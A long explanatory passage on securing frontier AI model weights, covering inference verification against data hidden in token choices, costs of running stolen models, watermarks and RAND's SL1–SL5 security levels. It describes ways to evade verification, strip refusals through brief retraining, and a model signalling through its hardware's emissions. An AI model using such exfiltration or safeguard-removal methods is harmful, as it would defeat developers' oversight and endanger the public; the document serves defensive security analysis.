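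To find such evidence, the provider logs each question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then recomputes the token choices in a random sample of answers, using a clean copy of the model. This takes less server time than producing the answers did, because the server can process a finished answer all at once instead of writing it token by token. The server doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

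Checking is difficult because even computers that nobody has tampered with can give different outputs for the same input. They round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If the random number in the example was 0.59999, one machine might write "sofa" and another "chair". The checker has to accept either word, so a thief can hide one bit of data in the choice between them without being detected.

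The team measured how much data a thief could still send under this defence, using four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters and 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the thief could send less than 0.5% of the data that the same text could otherwise carry, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit that assumes the thief uses every choice the checker would accept, and a real thief would probably send less.

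The paper is inconsistent about how often the checker wrongly flags an honest token. Its abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², which is 1%, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is 0.01%. The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the plots show the rate in percent. On average, a 1% rate would produce five false alarms in a 500-token answer, while a 0.01% rate would produce one in every 20 such answers. The rate excludes a milder category of "suspicious" tokens, which the team kept below 0.5% of the total. Even at the lower rate, a busy service would have too many alarms to investigate individually, so its security team would have to look for accounts or machines that set off unusually many.

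The paper's traffic figures are similarly muddled. In its example of a 1-terabyte model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, the theft takes about one day without the check and more than 200 days with it. But "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, so the unprotected theft would take eight days. The unit should evidently be gigabytes, since the paper uses 1 terabyte a day elsewhere. The slowdown is 200-fold with either unit.

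That slowdown is relative to a thief who can choose every token freely and so send about 16 bits with each. The thief in Brown's model already hides only about five bits in each word to keep the text looking natural, so verification would slow that thief by roughly 50 times. That would still turn 188 days into about 25 years, too long for any stolen model to be worth having. But the tests covered only text, so they don't show whether verification would slow theft as much from a service that sends out pictures.

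A commercial service may also be harder to check than the test systems were. When the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, about 5% of the positions in the text had more than one possible next token, compared with only 0.2% for a Llama model the team ran itself. More variation in the absence of theft means more false alarms or more room for a thief to hide data. Many providers also speed up their service by having a small model draft text for a larger one to approve. Some versions of this method, which the team didn't test, would let a thief hide more data.

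Anthropic, where one of the paper's authors works, has started to build something similar. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports in an October update that a prototype running on the company's production systems checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. The company has also begun signing all tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has already revealed one rare, harmless fault.

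The project's stated purpose, though, was to detect attackers who had secretly altered a model, not to prevent theft (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). The two aims overlap but differ, because a thief can run exactly the right model and still hide data by tampering with its choice of words. A check that looks only at which weights were used could miss that data. To catch it, the check also has to reproduce the random choices used to select the words.

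### Ways around the limits and checks

Inference verification only works if the intruder hasn't also broken into the checking system. The trusted server has to work as intended, the logs have to be complete, and the intruder mustn't be able to predict which answers the server will check or control the sampling seeds. An intruder who could choose the seeds could try different ones until the model, run correctly, produced the text they wanted, and that text would pass the check.

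These conditions are hard to meet when an intruder has already taken over the main servers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving the checking server to a different team, isolating it from other systems, and running a version of the code from before the break-in. These measures are easier to apply to the checker than to the main service, because the checker doesn't have to be fast and sends out very little data.

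Checking answers after they have gone out also detects a theft without stopping it. A provider could hold each answer until it was checked, but customers would wait longer, and the provider would need to check every answer instead of a sample. Otherwise, the provider has to trace the alarms to a machine or a group of accounts and shut them down before the thief has enough of the model to be useful.

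Some thefts of weights bypass the text of the model's answers. An intruder might encode data in tiny delays between messages, a side channel that checking the text can't detect. Sending messages at regular intervals would block much of this channel. A dishonest engineer with a valid login might copy a checkpoint to outside storage, a badly configured research job might save one where anybody can read it, or somebody might carry a drive out of the building. An egress limit can stop the engineer's upload if it covers the research systems as well as the ones that serve customers, but it can't stop someone from carrying out a drive.

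Encrypted backups can remove the protection that the weights' large size provides. A thief who has already copied a backup from a poorly guarded storage system only needs to steal the key from the main data centre. A typical key is 256 bits long. At the rate in Brown's model, a thief with a single account could hide it in one page of text.

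## What stolen weights are worth and what can be done after a theft

To use the model, a thief who has the whole file outside the data centre still needs chips with enough memory to hold it, software that does the model's calculations in the right order, and money to keep the chips running. Open-weight models show what this takes, because their developers publish files of about the same size.

### Getting the model to run

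DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion weights. Its developer stores most of them in 4 bits each, so the file takes up about 0.9 terabytes. vLLM is a free program that runs models, and its guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro* includes several set-ups that use a single server with eight chips.

The chips' memory has to hold the weights and the working data for every conversation in progress. The table shows how much memory a 1-terabyte model would leave for that data, using memory sizes from the chip rental company Spheron and the chipmaker AMD.

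| Server with eight of these chips | Total memory | Left after loading 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 640 GB | Too small |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,128 GB | 128 GB |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,536 GB | 536 GB |
| AMD MI355X | about 2,470 GB | about 1,470 GB |

The cheapest adequate server on Spheron's list had eight H200s and cost $38.40 an hour in early November 2026, or about $28,000 a month. One such server would be enough for a few users. NVIDIA calculates that its set-up for the latest V4 Pro has room for about 3.1 million tokens of conversation, enough for three maximum-length requests at once or nearly 50 of 64,000 tokens each. But DeepSeek designed V4 Pro to need unusually little memory per conversation, and many other models of that size would leave room for less.

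Buying the hardware costs far more. An H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. A thief would need two servers, and their 16 chips alone would have cost $544,000.

Chips are also scarce. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a large group of linked chips, called a cluster, to "trying to buy drugs". Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median price of the newest chips at $2.12 an hour in October 2024 and $5.45 in November 2026. But one server is much easier to find than a cluster, and a state may already have plenty of chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power.

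The software a thief would need is harder to judge. vLLM's programmers have written the code to run V4 Pro, but nobody has published the equivalent for Claude or GPT. The sizes of the matrices in a stolen file would reveal much of the architecture, but probably not all of it. V4 Pro, for example, combines two ways of compressing its record of earlier text, stores some weights at higher precision than others, and expects conversations in a particular format. If a thief got such a detail wrong, the model might produce nonsense, or it might work slightly worse, which would be harder to notice. An intruder on an inference server could probably avoid the problem by copying the code too, since it is tiny compared with the weights, but someone who found the weights in an old backup might have to reconstruct the code.

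### The cost of inference

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports tests with requests of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. When each user received 50 tokens a second, one chip handled 1,599 tokens a second, counting input and output. SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $0.30 to $0.45 per million tokens, depending on what the operator pays for chips. At Sarı's median rental price, the cost would be about $0.95 per million.

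At that speed, a server with eight B200s could process 1.1 billion tokens a day. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, its simulated company network, so the server could handle about eleven attempts a day. Renting it for a day at the median price would cost roughly $1,050. Eleven attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 would have cost about $935 at Anthropic's prices, based on AISI's figure of $85 each. The comparison is rough, because a server can skip some computation when an agent rereads the same text. Still, it suggests that saving money is a poor reason for a small user to steal a model.

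Running a stolen model as a public service takes many more chips than running it privately. Suppose that 100,000 people each used a million tokens a day, which is plausible if they run programming agents. The thief would need about 724 B200s running continuously, which would cost $95,000 a day at the median rental price or $30,000 at SemiAnalysis's lowest price. Demand also varies during the day, so a real service would need more chips to handle the peaks. Kimi K3 is a larger model. AMD says eight MI355Xs can hold it, but its developer recommends 64 or more chips in production, according to Northflank, a software hosting company.

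All these figures depend on V4 Pro using only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. A stolen model that used more weights per token would cost more to run.

### What the thief gets that a customer doesn't

A thief with their own copy doesn't have to worry about the developer's logs, a closed account, or a government order to switch the model off. They can also keep repeating a request the model refuses, with no provider who might notice. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals of its hacking tasks by trying those tasks a few more times.

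Removing the refusals through further training is often easy, according to AISI. Some developers have tried a stronger measure called unlearning, which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers have undone leading unlearning methods by training models on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject. The knowledge was evidently still in the weights. Even if a developer did erase it, a capable model could use the same information if someone included it in a prompt.

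Training on ten examples costs almost nothing compared with developing a model. It takes more memory than inference, so a thief with a trillion-weight model might have to rent several servers, but ten of Spheron's H200 servers would cost only about $9,200 for a day. This figure is illustrative rather than measured, since most published experiments use much smaller models.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that would take about as much work to remove as training a new model. So far the results are discouraging. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that models designed to resist retraining remain vulnerable to simpler methods that need no training.

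*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also casts doubt on a defense that had looked more promising: leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The paper compared a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. Merely rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in a different form made it appear about as resistant to tampering as the filtered one. The resistance may therefore have come from how hard the weights in that form were to change through training, rather than from missing knowledge. A thief who knew this could presumably rewrite the weights in a form that was easier to train.

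It is also hard to compare defences, because researchers test them with different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt to fix this. It tests 21 open models, some with added defences, against the same nine attacks.

A thief may not even need to remove anything. Models built for vetted professionals, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, already carry out most advanced attack requests.

### How long the advantage lasts

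A stolen model loses value as other people's models get better and cheaper, even though the stolen model itself doesn't get worse. Its value to the thief depends on what else they could use, and for someone who wants no oversight, the best alternative is an open-weight model.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index combining many tests. The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months, at the upper end of AISI's estimate of four to seven. The US government's testers at CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the leading open model in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February and clearly worse than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

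How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and estimates a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to real work. Results for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, also depend on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but came behind both on a test of building working attacks.

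If open models lag by about half a year, a slow theft could be nearly worthless. The 188-day theft of compressed weights described earlier would end at about the time an open model of similar ability came out.

Prices fall quickly as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, and another that gives factors of about 3 and 24 for two mathematics tests. In AISI's July tests, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Both models always solved these tasks, so the saving may not extend to harder ones. But if prices fall tenfold a year, the going price drops to about a third in six months, and a thief who hoped to sell cheap access would soon have trouble finding customers.

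### The case that theft matters little

These figures make a reasonable argument against worrying much about stolen weights. Stealing them is difficult and may fail, and a free download will roughly match the stolen model within a year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip caught up with the frontier in a year or less. A rival company that wants to catch up sooner can distil the model by training on its answers, with much less risk.

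The argument mostly holds for an ordinary criminal, who can already do a lot of damage with open models. It is weaker for a thief who can use the model quickly or improve it.

Attackers can do a lot of damage in six months. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received them. An attacker with a better model could exploit many such openings in six months and keep hidden access to the victims' networks afterwards. Defenders often can't move that fast. A critic of releasing dangerous models openly, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

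The average gap also doesn't show sudden jumps in capability. Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3, announced in August, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. That means early 2026, before Mythos Preview, so someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would probably still have been ahead of every open model four months later. The Decoder also reports that Chinese models remain well behind the leading American ones in CAISI's tests, although both are improving.

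A capable thief could improve a stolen model with further training. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and, in a statement quoted by SemiAnalysis, attributed every gain to further training. DeepSeek's August release of V4 Pro kept the structure of the earlier preview, but its score on DeepSWE, a programming test, rose from 12.8 to 62.7. A state laboratory with its own researchers could do similar work on a stolen model, or train its own models on the stolen model's answers with no limit on the number of questions, though a criminal gang probably couldn't do either.

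Theft may also change what the developer does. A company with a six-month lead can spend two of those months testing its next model. If it believes a rival has stolen its current one, it may assume its lead is gone and cut the testing short, even if the thief never uses the stolen model. This is a guess about behaviour, and a theft could equally prompt a company to slow down and repair its security.

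### Responding to a leak

When an outsider uses a stolen key or a borrowed login, the provider can block further requests by cancelling the credential. Someone who has stolen a model's weights can run the model without sending requests to the developer, so the developer can't block them this way.

The developer should still withdraw the credentials the intruder used, because the intruder may not have finished. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so cutting the connection halfway through could keep most of the model's value from the intruder. An intruder who has finished may be waiting for the next model. If a thief has copied an encrypted backup but doesn't yet have the key, the developer has to destroy every copy of that key before the thief gets one. Changing the key on the developer's own systems won't protect the stolen backup, which still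 opens with the old key.

Investigators then have to find out how the intruder got in, which files they read and how much data they took. The version of the model they took also matters, because an unfinished checkpoint is less dangerous than a finished model with its refusals switched off. Good logs may answer these questions, but without them the developer may never know whether a copy exists.

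Cutting off access after a theft can't recover what was taken. Attackers stole customers' prompts for months from three companies that run AI models, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to such companies, dropped all three, which protects only later prompts.

A developer whose dangerous model has been stolen has practical reasons to warn people, whatever the law requires it to report. It still has the original, so it can use the model to look for software flaws the thief could find and tell the software makers first. It should probably also give more defenders access, because once an attacker has a copy, a limited release mainly restricts the people trying to stop them. A public announcement would reveal to the thief that the developer knows about the theft,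 but the developer can send private warnings before making one.

### Tracing a stolen copy

A **forensic watermark** is a hidden mark in the weights that shows where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues tested one that stores a 128-bit message, enough to record the time and the data centre or server. If a stolen copy turns up, the developer can read the message to learn where to look for the weakness, and can use the mark as evidence in court.

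The method spreads the message very thinly over many weights in one layer. In simplified form, to store one bit b, which is either +1 or −1, the developer picks R weights and a secret list of signs s₁, s₂ and so on, each also +1 or −1. Each weight wᵢ becomes wᵢ + γbsᵢ, where γ is a small number. To read the bit, the developer multiplies each weight by its secret sign and adds up the results:

Σ sᵢ(wᵢ + γbsᵢ) = Σ sᵢwᵢ + γbR

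The first term on the right is noise. Because the signs are random, the original weights mostly cancel out, leaving a total of around σ√R, where σ is the weights' usual spread. Brown and colleagues set γ to 6σ/√R, which makes the second term six times as large as that noise, so its sign reveals the bit. With a million weights, each one moves by only 0.6% of the usual spread, so someone without the secret signs would see nothing unusual.

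The team also chose changes that avoided the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights, and added an error-correcting code to repair a few misread bits. Computing the mark took 0.1 seconds on one chip, once the weights and data were loaded. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the whole message.

That is good evidence that the mark survives light retraining that isn't meant to remove it. The test didn't include deliberate attempts at removal, and a serious thief might also retrain much more heavily. In the same paper's compression experiment, repairing a small model took a billion tokens, over 800 times as many as in the watermark test. Marking each server's copy differently would identify the source more precisely, but a thief with two copies could compare them to find the differences.

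The watermark is easy enough to add that it is worth including anyway. It would be most useful for a leak like Mistral's, in which a customer's copy appeared in public. A separate mark for each customer could have identified the source. The watermark would not help if a spy agency kept a stolen model on its own machines, because the developer would have no file to examine.

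## Security levels and facilities built to resist states

A developer can do little once a spy agency has copied its weights, so it has to prevent the theft. To show how much security that takes, RAND matched its five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5, with five **security levels**, SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a level if it can withstand attackers in the class with the same number.

### The five levels

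The attacker classes are points on a continuous scale, and each class can do everything the weaker ones can. The security levels are also cumulative, so an SL3 system needs all the SL1 and SL2 measures as well as its own.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login; a log of who opens sensitive files |
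| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, not on laptops; hardware security keys; compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by several people for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Confidential computing; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; vetting of investors |
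| SL5 | OC5: the few operations that the most capable states care about most | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; bodyguards or similar protection for key people |

RAND sorted the measures into levels using its estimates of how often each of 38 attack techniques would succeed. A defence against a technique belongs in the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of making it work. Eight techniques matter only from SL4 upwards, because they are probably beyond criminals and insiders but not states. A company that has only worried about crime may have no defence against any of them.

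OC4 and OC5 differ mainly in how badly a state wants a particular target. RAND thinks the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

RAND also makes a weaker claim about the highest security level. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

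The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. No one has tested SL4 and SL5 against the attackers they describe, so they are best read as informed proposals.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants to make the top level achievable. Its main product so far is a preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote with help from a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA and security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft describes fairly concretely what RAND's strictest measures would involve.

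### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every copy of the weights needs guarding, so RAND's higher security levels allow fewer copies and fewer ways to reach them. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which even SL2 rules out. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines used for nothing else.

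RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that, against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is every program, account and device that an attacker can reach. Someone who can spend years looking will probably find a flaw in one of them, so removing an unnecessary program is safer than checking it for flaws.

RAND's experts disagreed on how many people should have access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A hardened interface makes this choice easier. It is a small program between the staff and the weights that carries out only a few kinds of request. For example, a researcher could ask it to test the model on 1,000 questions and receive the scores, but it would have no command for sending the weights. The interface has to be simple, because a flaw in it could expose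 the weights.

Some jobs, such as moving a model to another data centre, do require copying the file. For these, the developer can require two people's approval and enforce the rule by splitting the key that decrypts the weights between them. Suppose the key is 1011, though a real one would be far longer. The system gives one employee a random number, 0110, and the other 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back 1011. An employee with only one share learns nothing about the key, since every possible key remains equally likely.

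When two people must approve a request, a spy has to recruit both or deceive one of them. If employees approve dozens of requests a day, the second approver may agree without looking. The SL5 Standard requires at least one approver to come from the most thoroughly vetted staff, and the US government guidance it builds on suggests rotating the duty so that pairs have less opportunity to conspire.

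### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. In **confidential computing**, the hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference* explains that even a dishonest cloud company with full control of the server can't read what is inside. Confidential computing protects customers' questions as well as the weights.

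The developer also has to know that a machine is genuine before sending it the weights. The machine proves this through a process called attestation:

1. As the machine starts, its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a number that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
3. A separate computer, the keyserver, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.
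4. If both are right, the keyserver releases the key that decrypts the weights.

Anthropic points out that the keyserver ultimately determines which programs are trusted. An intruder who could add a malicious program to the approved list would get the weights without breaking any encryption. Anthropic is therefore considering letting other organisations check the code and run their own keyservers. Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, describes attestation as a way to confirm that a program won't copy or leak the data. Attestation can confirm this only if someone has examined the program first, because the fingerprint identifies the running program but doesn't show whether it is safe.

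RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next big step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. It still has serious weaknesses, and chipmakers generally don't promise that it will stop physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could extract secret attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look genuine, and the keyserver might then send it the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker needs physical access to the server first, which is one reason SL5 also requires guards and locked rooms.

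Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips depend on the server's main processor, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protections also exposes the AI chip. They want AI chips that control their own memory, whatever the rest of the server does.

More subtly, an intruder may combine approved operations into something harmful. A chip might be allowed to copy a block of memory, add two blocks together and send out a result, all of which an AI model needs. By running these steps in the wrong order, an intruder could read out the weights. The chip could refuse to run any sequence that the developer hadn't approved, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the developer could merge the small steps into larger ones and verify that no combination of these leaks data. This doesn't require a new chip, but it makes the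 developer's software more complicated.

Chips take years to design, and a manufacturer can't add most of these features afterwards. A developer that wants them in 2029 has to start negotiating with chipmakers well before then.

### Isolation and one-way links

At SL5, the weights are kept on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to the outside world. Under the SL5 Standard, researchers work in an isolated outer area called the SL5 Network, which contains sealed and separately isolated "Weight Enclaves". The machines that read the weights are inside these enclaves and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Nobody may write and test code inside an enclave. Experiments, including those designed by AI models, run in the outer area, and a physical limit on outgoing data keeps an intruder from taking the whole weight file quickly.

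Each enclave has to fit in one building. Enclaves in different buildings can't share a network link, so staff have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Other connections between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

Even a disconnected computer gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is doing. The Standard calls for metal-shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies, so only one ten-billionth of a signal's power should escape. The shielding also guards against an AI model that learns to send messages by varying its own machine's emissions. The rooms have no windows or wireless devices, and people enter through a pair of doors that can't both be open at once.

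A model is only useful if people can query it, so some data has to cross the gap. A **data diode** is a link that carries data in only one direction. In a simple version, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. No software can send data back through the fibre, because the receiving end has no light source.

A service would need one diode for questions coming in and another for answers going out. The incoming link can't leak weights, and the outgoing link can't carry an attacker's commands into the facility. However, someone who got malicious code inside by another route could still hide pieces of the weights in outgoing answers, so the facility also needs to limit and check what it sends. Diodes are also awkward to use because the receiver can't report damaged messages, so the sender has to include error-correction data or send everything more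 than once.

### Suppliers and staff

An air gap doesn't help if the developer installs a tampered chip. The Standard requires a developer to list its suppliers by importance, extend its security rules to their subcontractors, and inspect hardware with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. The developer also tests a sample of new AI chips to check that they reject unsigned code and keep the server from reading protected memory.

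Random sampling is better at catching sloppy manufacturing than deliberate tampering. If an agency tampers with one chip in a delivery of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including it, and inspectors might miss the change even then. Governments can help by steering companies away from risky suppliers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the purchase of Chinese components for them.

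The Standard treats training data as another kind of supply, since outsiders can plant text that corrupts a model. New data is held in a separate area for automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

The Standard sorts staff into five tiers, from ordinary employees to custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a form based on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company interviews people in the top two tiers and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Employees in the middle tier have to report foreign contacts, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

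Only custodians may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. These rules resemble a government clearance, but a company can check only the records that private employers may lawfully see, so a foreign agent with a clean public record could pass.

### The Standard's aims and gaps

The Standard's web edition of 4 June had 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, physical protection and personnel security. The Standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each control, the draft reproduces NIST's text and adds what SL5 requires. It covers only things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce, and leaves most other controls to later versions.

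The task force doesn't expect developers to work at SL5 all the time. It wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its earlier description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gave a range of three to six months for the switch and warned that, on the current path, AI would probably automate AI research before anyone reached SL5.

That prospect explains the Standard's design. Its main intended user is a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more for internal work than for serving customers. Such a developer could disconnect the model without losing its main business. The Standard does much less for a model whose weights also serve customers outside the enclave, because a thief can attack that copy instead.

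The three main unresolved questions in the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* are whether private vetting is good enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, and whether long-distance links can be secured against states at all. If the links can't be secured, training one model across several sites might become impossible. The draft suggests, as a speculative alternative, sending each day's training updates between sites on physical drives.

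Smaller questions include how low the limits on outgoing data should be, how to screen staff who aren't US citizens, and how much employee monitoring California and Illinois allow. The task force also doesn't know whether suitable AI chips will be ready in time. The plan to protect weights during use depends on those chips, so a delay would leave a major weakness in the design.

### RAND's inference centres and NIST's draft

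RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes. It also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component does what its specification says. Such a proof covers every possible input, but it can't show that the specification was right or that nobody tampered with the physical component.

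RAND concludes that such centres can be built now with proven technology. This seems to contradict its 2024 judgement, but the new design accepts limited connectivity, software that doesn't change and very restricted physical access. Because of these limits, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026) presented similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* in March, when Comer was at RAND. Their data centre would tolerate delays and interruptions, run on custom equipment and have almost no staff on site. They saw little promise in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

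An agency that asks a fixed model to analyse secret documents may find these limits acceptable, but a company that updates its software every day couldn't work that way. RAND's claim also concerns a plan. RAND recommends starting detailed design and building prototypes, so there is no public evidence yet of how well a finished centre would withstand an attack.

NIST's draft guide SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), is broader and much less demanding. It divides a data centre's computing environment into four zones, for computing, storage, management and outside access, and describes the threats to each. Some are easy to overlook. For instance, many servers contain a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and update the machine remotely, and an intruder who controls it can operate below the operating system and its defences.

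The draft recommends confidential computing, extensive logging and human approval for critical actions, but does not specify what kind of attacker a data centre must withstand. It discusses supply-chain and insider threats but leaves detailed guidance on both to other work.

| | SL5 Standard | RAND's inference centres | NIST SP 800-239 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Training, research and internal use on an isolated network | Running finished models | Computing, storage, management and access in AI data centres generally |
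| Leaves out | Public service; controls that need little lead time | Training; most commercial services | Site, building, power and cooling, supply chain, personnel |
| Attacker in mind | OC5 | OC5 | No particular class |
| Status | Draft, with a 2028/2029 target | Design awaiting prototypes | Draft; public comments closed on 25 September |

The plans also conflict over training across several data centres. Guo and Tomlinson treat this as a normal way to get enough power and computing, and suggest ways to think about its risks, but the SL5 Standard would forbid a network link between the enclaves that such training uses. NIST acknowledges that there are no established standards for AI data centre security. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a think tank's study of existing rules, covered only training centres with a single owner and user because other arrangements create more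 problems.

### Can anything stop a determined state?

Some security practitioners think SL5 is unattainable for weights in constant use, because the chips have to decrypt the weights, people have to repair the machines, and suppliers have to deliver parts. A state can spend years trying to exploit all of these and needs to succeed only once. These practitioners also expect companies to reject the most inconvenient measures, adopt weaker ones and call them equivalent.

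To have an 80% chance of preventing a model's theft for two years, a developer must keep the chance of theft below about 0.93% a month (0.9907^24 ≈ 0.80). Nobody can confirm such a low figure from experience, because a theft may never be discovered. A developer can hire skilled teams to attack its facility, but even the best team has less time and fewer secret techniques than an OC5 operation.

RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker has to defeat several defences in a row. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an attacker had a 60% chance of getting past each layer and the layers really were independent, the chance of getting past them all would be 36% with two layers, 13% with four and 1.7% with eight. If there were also a 10% chance that one corrupt administrator could bypass everything, the risk with eight layers would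 be about 12%. Adding a ninth layer would then barely reduce the risk, and the developer would do better to limit what administrators can do.

There is also a good case for strong security even if it sometimes fails. A leading state can run many ordinary operations but few top-priority ones. If a facility can withstand the ordinary ones, the state has to use a top-priority operation to steal a model, and might have to give up spying on a missile programme to do so. Delaying a theft also helps, because the model loses value as open-weight models catch up.

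This reasoning justifies spending money on security, but not every decision a developer might base on that security. Suppose a company believes a model would be catastrophic in a hostile state's hands, and builds it only because it expects an SL5 facility to contain it. A 12% chance of theft could be a good reason not to build that model, even though it would be an excellent result for a model the company was going to build anyway.

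In an essay for the think tank IFP, some members of RAND's 2024 team have called for a national effort to reach SL5. Government help would address one of the critics' points, since agencies could vet staff and share warnings in ways that companies can't, but it wouldn't make companies accept the inconvenience.

### What isolation costs

Neither RAND's studies nor the SL5 Standard estimates how much SL5 would cost or how much it would reduce productivity. RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly with each level. Its experts argued most about the measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

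By a rough estimate from the Standard's rules, keeping two custodians in a secure room around the clock would take 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs before counting holidays. The custodians would be busy, because hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and each outside technician who came to replace a part would need an escort. A developer could leave broken machines until a scheduled visit, but would then have to buy spares.

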